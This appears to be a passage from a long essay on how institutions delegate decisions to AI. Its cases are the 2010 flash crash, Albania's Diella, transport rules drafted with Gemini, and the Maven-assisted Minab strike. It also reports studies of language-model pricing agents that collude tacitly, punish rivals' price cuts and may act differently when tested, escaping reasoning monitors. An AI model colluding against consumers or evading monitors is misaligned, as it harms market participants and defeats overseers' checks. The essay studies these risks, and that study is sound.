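The fund's program was risky partly because it set its selling pace by the market's trading volume. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders then double the volume to 40,000 by passing contracts back and forth among themselves, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyer has arrived. Those traders also couldn't absorb everything the fund wanted to sell. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, 8% of the fund's planned sale.

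### Five months to explain, and years of dispute

The agencies' staffs released a preliminary report 12 days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final version to 30 September, so it took 147 days to explain a fall that lasted less than five minutes.

Even then, the staffs could be sure of little. According to the SEC Historical Society, their firmest conclusion was that a large automated sale can cause extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores prices. They also criticised high-frequency traders for following the trend and withdrawing as the market dropped. Kirilenko and colleagues, whose early work had informed the report, later found that these traders adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way during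 the crash as on the three days before it, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. An investigator looking for a malfunction in the high-frequency programs might well have found none.

Researchers even disagreed about what the fund had done. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never placed orders that would trade immediately, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen had found in earlier versions of *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) that half of its orders were of that kind. They also suggested another cause, that arbitrage between Chicago and the stock market may have broken down, so the fund could sell only to buyers in Chicago. If so, regulators should watch the links between markets for early signs of trouble, as one of the two researchers recommends in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*.

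Almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, a trader living in Britain, with spoofing, or placing orders he did not intend to fill in order to mislead other traders. His program allegedly placed four to six very large sell orders at once, kept them a few steps above the best available price so that nobody would accept them, and later cancelled nearly all of them. The CFTC alleged that he ran the program for more than two hours just before the crash, put almost $200 million of downward pressure on the price, and thereby contributed to the conditions behind the crash.

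Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* summarises his admissions, including at least $12.8 million in illegal gains, but does not mention the flash crash. Reuters' *'Flash crash' trader sentenced to time served* (2020) reports that he was sentenced to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

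Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined the full record of orders and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They consider the staffs' explanation, a badly executed sale in an unsettled market, sufficient. The CFTC's figures also make it less likely that his program alone caused the crash, since he allegedly used it on over 400 trading days and almost all of them passed without one. But Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out that other programs reacted to orders like his and drove buyers away. To check, they would need the specifications of the programs trading that day, which outside analysts don't have.

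### Why reading one program would not have been enough

The fund's selling rule fits in one sentence, and a careful reader could have seen the danger of ignoring the price. But Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes the order as large but basically unremarkable, from a company that had made similar trades for decades. To predict a crash, the reader would also have needed to know how many buyers remained, how quickly other programs would resell what they bought, and whether arbitrageurs would keep connecting the markets. None of this was in the fund's program. The market resembled the invented agency, where lapsed claims tripled although neither model had changed.

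Investigators also can't rerun the afternoon's trading with one program removed, as an agency can rerun a claim with one fact changed. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the market may have been so unstable that any of millions of actions could have set off the collapse. If so, identifying the one that did may not be very useful.

It is easier to study what makes a market fragile than to explain a particular crash. In a simulation, Aldrich and colleagues found that the chance of another flash crash depended on the ratio of high-frequency traders using up other people's offers to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth. A regulator could monitor something like that ratio without reading the traders' programs. The simulation is only one possible account of the crash, but it shows that people may understand a type of failure well enough to act on it while still disagreeing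 about what caused a particular case.

### What a trading pause can do

The exchange stopped the futures market without knowing why it was falling. Many investors leave stop orders, instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level, and each sale can set off the next. The exchange's software checked whether these orders were about to move the price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent, and if so, it suspended trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders were filled. An auction then set a new starting price.

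Regulators extended this approach to shares before they had a full explanation of the crash. The head of the SEC also testified that by 20 May, the stock exchanges and the securities industry's own regulator had proposed five-minute pauses to prevent severe swings in individual S&P 500 stocks. The final report came more than four months later. The quick response supports Rost's suggestion that people may keep the power to correct systems they no longer understand.

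It is less clear that the pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a fund tracking the S&P 500 were arriving later and later as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. The pause may have been necessary for this, or it may have mattered less than the regulators believed. The pause also applied only to the futures, and more than three minutes after it ended, Accenture's shares fell to one cent. Even the 9.2% fall was too small to trigger a separate mechanism for halting the whole stock market.

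Pauses suit markets because prices quickly reveal that something is wrong and because most investors lose little by waiting five seconds. At a benefits agency, a thousand wrongful refusals may not suddenly change any figure that managers watch, and suspending decisions for a month would leave the cannery worker without money. Pauses also leave the underlying weakness in place, and the pound had a flash crash of its own in October 2016. They don't protect against steady harm either, such as prices that stay slightly too high for years.

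### Collusion with no agreement to find

Newer trading programs that learn by trial and error could cause that kind of steady harm. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates several speculators who have private information about what an asset is worth. Heavy buying pushes up the price the buyer pays, so the speculators earn more as a group if they all hold back. But each can earn still more by trading heavily while the others hold back.

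Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a version with two traders. Each trader's average profit is proportional to

β(1 − λ(β + β′))

where β is how heavily it trades on its information, β′ is how heavily its rival does, and λ, about 0.47, is how far their orders move the price. If the competitive profit is 100, the formula gives:

| | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
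|---|---|---|
| Both compete (β = 0.71) | 100 | 100 |
| Both hold back (β = 0.53) | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| First trades heavily (0.80), second holds back (0.53) | 127 | 84 |

Human cartels deter cheating by punishing members who do it. Dou and colleagues found that learning programs could also earn more than the competitive profit, without communicating. When prices revealed fairly clearly how heavily others had traded, the programs held back after moderate price movements and traded aggressively after large ones, which worked as a punishment. When random trading obscured this information, a flaw in how the programs learned also kept profits high. Bad luck made aggressive trading look unprofitable, so the programs stopped trying it and never discovered their mistake. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In both cases, an investigator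 would find no messages or shared plan, which are the kinds of evidence competition law focuses on.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement. Brown has a point about the word, particularly when the programs have merely failed to learn a better strategy. But whatever the behaviour is called, other investors may get worse prices, and a regulator has to decide whether to intervene.

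Tran and Yu test whether punishment is keeping profits high. They copy a running simulated market, force one program to cheat for one round in one copy, and compare its rival's response with the rival's behavior in the unaltered copy. Suppose both programs charge 1.81 and one is made to cut its price to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the altered copy but stays at 1.81 in the unaltered one, it is responding to the cut.

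They used this test on a small language model that they had trained to set prices against different rivals. Some versions trained against a rival that copied their last price, and others against one that kept undercutting them. Both kinds could earn about 96% of the extra profit available to a monopoly when they played against copies of themselves. The first kind ignored price cuts completely, while the second could match them in full, which made undercutting unprofitable, though only four of nine training runs produced a version that did this. A regulator who saw only prices and profits could not have told the two kinds apart, even though they might require different remedies.

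Checking that a model's written reasoning fits its behaviour is not enough to detect collusive pricing either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine language models set prices for 300 rounds and scored their profits on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56. With three, they scored 0.36 and 0.27, and most of the smaller open models scored below zero. GPT-5's written reasoning fitted its pricing pattern better than any other model's, so a check for unfaithful reasoning would not have flagged its pricing.

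Lee and Park's subtitle overstates the case by claiming that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect" collusion. The Claude models openly described cooperative aims, so a regulator looking for such statements could have found them. The regulator would then have to establish whether the statements matched the models' behavior. Tran and Yu found that most models that wrote about price wars never started one, and that only one of nine untrained pricing agents punished a rival's price cut. Lee and Park's scores measure profits, so they can't show whether their models would have done either. Both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 are more than a year old, and newer models may behave differently.

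Evidence from real markets is thinner. Lee and Park cite research showing that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) argues that electricity markets are particularly vulnerable to collusion because a few firms deal with one another repeatedly, but it presents collusion there as a hypothesis. The programs' goals matter too. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) simulated dealers with different aims, including one that could shift between seeking its own profit and reducing a rival's. They concluded that such adjustable incentives help competing programs coexist.

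Programs can also fail together without colluding. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that markets can work well even when individual traders are foolish, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. If many firms rent the same model, their mistakes may coincide, as in the formal work on algorithmic monoculture. A regulator who approved each firm's program separately could miss this shared risk, much as the regulators in Critch's production web scenario learn little from auditing companies.

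A regulator could require firms to submit their trading programs for tests like Tran and Yu's, which show how a program behaves without anyone having to interpret the model. Lee and Park warn that such tests may fail if a program recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. The regulator would also have to run rival firms' programs together in a realistic simulation of the market to learn how they affect one another.

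## What governments and companies delegate to AI now

Outside financial markets, it is harder to tell how far institutions let AI make decisions, because governments and companies announce plans and list tools much more often than they record what officials did with a particular output. Buying a tool isn't delegation, and neither is using it every day if people properly check its outputs before acting on them.

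### The US government's list

American law requires federal agencies to report how they use AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the White House, combines their reports into one inventory. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses across 56 agencies in 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller rise because it starts from a higher 2024 total. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) puts the 2024 total at about 2,133, probably from a later version of the list.

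Neither percentage measures how much more the agencies rely on AI. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, and this rise makes up more than a quarter of the total increase from 2,133 to 3,611. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's count rose mainly because it had begun to include research projects. Many entries are only plans. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses and had already retired about 9%.

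The inventory also leaves out some of the most important uses. It doesn't cover the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial products in bulk, because listing every instance would be impracticable. Those products include chatbots, and Eric Ueland, an OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given one to at least 10,000 employees. An employee could use a chatbot to assess all her cases without adding an entry to the inventory.

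A count of AI uses also gives each one the same weight. Suppose one agency has 40 tools that transcribe meetings, and another has a single model that recommends decisions on 50,000 benefit claims a year. The first has 40 times as many uses, but only the second could be delegating decisions that matter to claimants. To find out whether it is, an outsider would need to know how often its staff reject the model's recommendations and how long they spend on each claim.

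Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, warn of many US government plans to hand sensitive functions to AI. FedScoop reports that the Administration for Children and Families, which funds social programmes, already uses two AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. A mistake could cost an organisation its funding. Whether this is delegation depends on whether an official reads the grant documents before acting, which is unclear from the description of the tools.

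### Does a human reviewer make a system low-risk?

AI use counts as "high-impact" when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must take extra precautions with these uses, such as assessing their effects, training staff and letting affected people appeal. High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, or roughly 430 entries. Agencies presumed another 110 uses were high-impact but then decided they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

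The Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement, relied on this argument for several tools. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls the argument a loophole because an agency can always say that a person made the final decision. Froude, who works for the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that officials can't review an output independently because reading it influences what they do next.

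Stated that broadly, the argument would also cover a tip from a colleague, which influences officials too. Experiments also show that human reviewers catch some of a model's mistakes, though often not enough. Froude's main example, the department's border surveillance towers, is more convincing. The towers use AI to assess whether a moving object is likely to be a person, and they alert agents. The department says the towers are not high-impact because the AI only reports the presence of something it was trained to detect. But agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts largely determine where they go.

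A border agent who answers an alert will quickly see if the software has mistaken a cow for a person, so an arrest rests partly on what the agent sees. The choice of where to send agents has no comparable check, because nobody reviews the people and places the software didn't flag. If it flags one stretch of the border more readily than another, each arrest may look well founded even though the overall pattern of enforcement comes from the software.

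Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether a system is part of the decision-making process at all. That test is harder to evade, but it would also cover many minor tools. Under the present wording, the department would have a stronger case if it published how often agents reject an output. An agency whose staff reject 30% of recommendations after looking at the evidence has some reason to say that people decide. If they reject one in a thousand, either the system is extremely accurate or the review is a formality, and the label should not depend on the agency's assurance that the system is accurate.

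### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania announced that an AI system named Diella would become a minister and oversee public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. The prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a way to end corruption in tenders. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) explains that Diella began as a chatbot that the state's information technology agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

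Diella has far less power than its title suggests. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human still answers for it. More than a year later, Rama was still describing its work on tenders mostly in the future tense. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reproduces a speech in which he said that the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers to assemble a file on each business, so bidders would not have to collect the documents themselves. It would also supervise how officials write technical specifications, set spending limits and evaluate bids. According to the agency's summary of the speech, humans will still make the decisions.

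The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of introducing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Diella's part in the launch was to present the new procurement model in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Neither the target nor the message was a decision on a tender, and the AI system can't have awarded one because the government hasn't built it yet.

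A losing bidder therefore has no decision by Diella to appeal. Albanian law lets bidders complain to a Public Procurement Commission, which could presumably overturn an unlawful award whatever software helped prepare it. Challenging an award would be harder if it relied heavily on an assessment by Diella that nobody could explain. Supervising the specifications could matter even more, because a specification that only one company can meet decides the tender before anyone bids.

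Diella also can't be more trustworthy than the people who control it. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that investigators are examining the agency that developed Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The allegations concern people, and nobody has shown that the software was involved. But whoever maintains such a system can choose its instructions and the registers it reads, and could be tempted to hide favouritism in those choices.

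Rama's own figures suggest that AI isn't necessary for progress. He said officials awarded 31% of contracts through direct negotiation without public notice in 2012, and 2.4% in the latest full year. If those numbers are right, ordinary rules and administration brought most of the improvement, since the new AI system did not yet exist.

### Transport rules written with Gemini

The US Department of Transportation appears to have gone further than Albania. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to use a version of Google's Gemini to draft regulations on matters such as aircraft safety, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. According to a staff member briefed on the matter, the department had already used AI to draft an actual rule for the Federal Aviation Administration.

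The department had not published that rule at the time, so outsiders couldn't compare the draft with the final text or judge how carefully anyone had checked it. The clearest evidence of what officials intended is a December 2025 demonstration attended by more than 100 employees. The presenter told them that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule. He typed in a topic, and the model produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation. Another employee understood that the staff's job would be to proofread.

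Gregory Zerzan, the department's chief lawyer, told a meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. Complex regulations normally take months or years to write and revise. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office, so it would have fewer people to check more drafts.

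A proofreader can find a wrong date in a draft regulation, or a citation to a case that doesn't exist. Finding an overlooked conflict with an older pipeline rule is harder, because the reviewer has to know the older rule. Checking for every such conflict means redoing much of the original work.

One employee recalled that the presenter also dismissed most of what goes into the introductions to these documents as "word salad". That is a serious mistake, because the introductions set out the agency's reasons for a rule, and American courts judge the rule by the reasons the agency gave when it issued it. If Gemini supplies those reasons after officials have chosen the policy, a judge may be reviewing arguments that played no part in the choice. Human lawyers also write justifications after the fact, but in doing so a lawyer sometimes discovers that a rule has no good defence and tells her superiors,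 whereas a model told to produce a justification will usually produce one.

The plan could still prove sensible. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought agencies should try these tools with considerable scepticism. A model that searches old rules for conflicts might improve new ones, and the public can comment on most proposed rules before they take effect. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was leading a wider effort, and one thought the claim was largely marketing. ProPublica found one drafted rule and a plan to delegate, but establishing whether staff did more than proofread would require the edited drafts.

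### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help select weapons.

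There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156, including 120 children, while NDTV cites Iranian officials who put it at 168.

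Press reports based on unnamed officials agree that the first mistake was in American records, which still listed the school's site as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps because the land had once belonged to a military compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that satellite pictures had for years shown walls between the school and the base, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed the changes. One flagged them in 2019, but the note went unseen, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

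How Maven used the outdated record is less certain. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven listed the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes, which summarises their account, adds that Maven reduced the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

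In March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed a common human error. The accounts are compatible. People failed to update a record, and that mistake could have put the school on a list drawn up by hand. If the later account is right, Maven passed the mistake on, and officers who trusted the recommendation didn't look for the playground. GZERO Media cautions that people have started to blame AI for such failures even without evidence that anyone used it.

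The speed of the campaign makes it plausible that targets were poorly checked. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told him that operators had extremely little time to review each target. The rate alone doesn't prove that reviews were short, because 50 reviewers working in parallel around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on every target, and officers may have prepared many of the targets before the war. An investigator would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on this site and which pictures they opened.

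According to NDTV, Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, called platforms like Maven "instrumental" in managing the war but said the forces using their output are responsible for how they use it. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That may be true in a narrow sense, since software can work exactly as designed and still process a false record.

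Anthropic's language model Claude was also part of the system. Officials told The New York Times that Claude did not directly create targets but was used with Maven to identify points of interest. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). If Amodei didn't know, Anthropic, the supplier of an important component, could not have explained Claude's part in the decision to a victim's family or a court.

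Olson also writes that hours before the attack on Iran, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. The military kept using it because it was so embedded in military systems that replacing it would take months. A delay of months is very different from a permanent loss of control, but the order did not take effect immediately even though it came from the commander-in-chief, and few institutions have a head with more formal authority.

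The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, according to O'Connor. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although an official said the military had evidence almost at once that the school had been hit. KEYT reported that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a first version of the findings in April and Central Command has held it since. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay the release until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

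Of the government cases, Minab comes closest to delegation in the strong sense, because insiders allege that officers adopted a machine's recommendation with too little checking, and the result was irreversible. The case is weaker evidence about unreadable models, because the false label was an ordinary database entry that anyone with access could have compared with a photograph, and the public remains uninformed because of official secrecy. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up the old problem of unchallenged assumptions, and that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

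### Who writes the code at AI companies

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. An Anthropic spokesperson put the share across the company at 70% to 90%, Fortune reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026). Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said he had not edited code by hand for more than two months. Models have improved a great deal since that report in January.

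The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of delegation, for much the same reason that a count of uses is. Suppose an engineer decides what a program should do, asks a model to write it, reads every line and has the model correct two mistakes. AI has written all of the code, but she could explain it to a colleague. Another engineer might accept the same program just because it passed its tests. The company's figures would record both programs as 100% AI-written.

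For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of it. They tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check or unimportant and to keep design decisions for themselves. But company logs showed them giving Claude more freedom over time. Between February and August, the number of actions Claude Code took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to 21.

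Some of the staff worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise the model. They also noticed that when it solved a problem, they no longer learned about the surrounding system by working through the problem themselves. Others thought this was no worse than earlier moves to programming languages that hide the details of the machine. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a compiler translates those languages for the machine by fixed rules, while a language model may misread what its user wanted. The worry about losing skills also fits Shen and Tamkin's results on debugging.

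Software is easier to check than benefit decisions because engineers can run it and see whether it works. They can also keep every version and undo a change. These checks are less useful if the same model writes the code and the tests, since a misunderstanding may affect both. The survey doesn't show how often that happens. It relies on self-reports from a non-random sample and is more than a year old, and AI has since taken over a much larger share of the work. Still, it suggests that in 2025 the engineers had delegated much more of the writing of code than of the responsibility for it.

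### What people hand over in private conversations

Anthropic has also looked for delegation in its customers' conversations. *Who's in Charge?*, which its researchers wrote with academics in January 2026, defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her about the forest, pressure her into ranking the economy above the forest, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

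Researchers can't see a person's values in a transcript, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025:

1. A small model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion.
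3. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as a user's vulnerability or habit of treating the AI as an authority.
4. For moderate and severe cases, it looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user's regret.

About 1,100 conversations in the sample (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

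Evidence of harm was rarer still. Users appeared to have acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have taken actions against their own values in 0.018%, roughly 270 cases. In some of these, people had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Other users delegated in the strong sense. They came back 50 or 100 times in one conversation for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, and seemed to use them with little or no change.

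The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot. The ratings of potential harm could be too high. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that a few mistakes could greatly change their measured rate. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%.

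The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over that year, though the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its model to earn approval could therefore unintentionally encourage people to hand over more of their judgement, which fits Christiano's worry about targets that are easy to measure.

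The sample contains people making decisions about their own lives, and the definition would miss much of what could go wrong in an office. It counts a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. If a model refused claims and a caseworker sent out the refusals without reading them, she might have no false beliefs and not be acting against her values, as long as the refusals were correct. She would not count as disempowered, even though she couldn't explain any of the refusals to a claimant.

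## Proposals for keeping institutions understandable

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026), a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues that AI could make institutions easier to follow than they have been for a century. Most of the case against opaque delegation assumes that AI makes them harder to follow. Caputo begins with existing problems. When the US Environmental Protection Agency last revised its limit on fine particles in the air, it took three years to change one number. It had to process 700,000 comments, and its introduction to the rule, which was supposed to be concise, was 200 pages long.

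Caputo traces the problem to 1887, when Congress created a commission to regulate the railways. New technologies need expert regulators, but judges, legislators and the public can't easily check experts' work. Courts therefore stopped judging whether an agency was right and instead checked whether it had kept a record, given reasons and answered objections. These procedures accumulated until they were also hard to follow. Only people could read the resulting paperwork, and there were never enough of them, but AI could now make reading it much cheaper.

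A chatbot tied to the official record could explain a proposed rule to a shopkeeper and cite the document behind each answer. A legislator's assistant could ask how an agency's estimate of costs and benefits would change under different assumptions. A benefits agency could replace its standard refusal letter with one that tells the claimant which evidence was missing and what she would need for an appeal. Caputo also points out that when a court overturns one caseworker's decision, her next decision may be no better, whereas a correction to a model applies to every later case. (So does a new mistake, which is the risk when everyone uses the same algorithm.)

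### Where AI should not decide

Caputo thinks AI can help most with routine decisions that apply fairly clear criteria to many people, such as benefit claims and permits. It could help write technical rules by summarising evidence and running models, but it can't remove scientific uncertainty. On questions about values, such as how to weigh a drug's safety against patients' access to it, AI should only set out the options and who would gain or lose from each, because a machine's answer would make a political choice look neutral.

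The boundary is less clear than it looks, because routine decisions also involve choices about values. The 0.60 threshold at the cannery worker's agency determines how many entitled people the agency will refuse in order to avoid paying people who aren't entitled. Caputo proposes making agencies record how they chose such settings, including which error rates they tolerate. A minister or journalist could then at least challenge those choices.

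### Fuller records and audits

Caputo proposes three legal changes. First, an agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each important system, and courts could examine it. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, data, accuracy for different groups, known weaknesses, past versions and the officials responsible. It would also record whether human reviewers ever overrule the system.

Second, an agency would have to give notice when an update materially changes results, the factors behind them or the people affected. Suppose seasonal workers make up a tenth of claimants, and an update cuts their approval rate from 60% to 45% while raising everyone else's from 71.1% to 72.8%. The overall rate stays at about 70%, so a manager watching only that figure would miss the change. Under Caputo's test, the agency would have to explain the change, much as it would if it had amended a written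 rule.

Under the third change, judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the required audits, including an independent one. Challengers could still win by proving a specific flaw. Houston's school district, which never checked its teacher scores, would not have received that presumption. The audits would have helped less with Robodebt, where the central problem was legal and officials misled the Ombudsman who asked about it.

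Audits also measure a system's average performance, so a model that is right 97% of the time can pass every audit and still wrongly refuse a claim. Audits would therefore not reduce a claimant's need for access to her file and a working appeal.

Caputo says the plan would fail unless the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what agencies do. Otherwise, the dossier would become one more layer of paperwork. The plan is untested, and whether it meets this condition could depend on how often suppliers update their models. One $500,000 audit a year, spread over 50,000 claims, adds $10 to each claim. If the supplier changes the model every month and each change needs a full audit, the added cost is $120 per claim, which is more than an hour of a specialist's time costs.

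### Explaining one opaque system with another

If a claimant needs a chatbot to understand the agency's model, and the judge needs another AI system to search the dossier, both depend on systems they can't inspect. The agency may also run the chatbot, and Caputo concedes that an agency could slant its explanations towards its preferred outcome without lying outright. He suggests that independent reviewers check samples of the explanations, and that people be able to sue over biased ones. He also accepts that a language model can invent reasons, and wants agencies to check stated reasons against the record and against the model's behaviour in similar cases, as the faithfulness tests do.

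Relying on an opaque AI helper is much less of a problem when people can check what it finds. If a claimant's chatbot reports that page 14 of her file contains three payslips the agency overlooked, she can look at the page, but if it reports that the agency's model is probably biased against seasonal workers, she has to trust the chatbot or find an expert. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites experiments in which people were better at telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones when they had sources they could check or inconsistencies they could notice.

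Lumbroso proposes that every important choice an AI system makes should come with the condition under which it would have chosen differently, in a form that somebody else can test. For example, a refusal might state that the agency would have paid at 26 weeks. If that is false, a test can expose it. Lumbroso illustrates the need with felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' responses to identical risk scores followed a racial pattern. Nobody had to record reasons that an outsider could assess, so the pattern appeared only in a later statistical study. The evidence that such records work is thin, since it comes mainly from Lumbroso's own software projects, with no comparison group.

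A second AI system could check the first by arguing against it, and experiments give this idea some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read. Two AI debaters argued for opposite answers and could quote passages from the story, and a program verified the quotes. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. An earlier study by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), found no benefit from a shorter exchange of arguments. Both studies used questions with a known answer, which many disputes with a government don't have.

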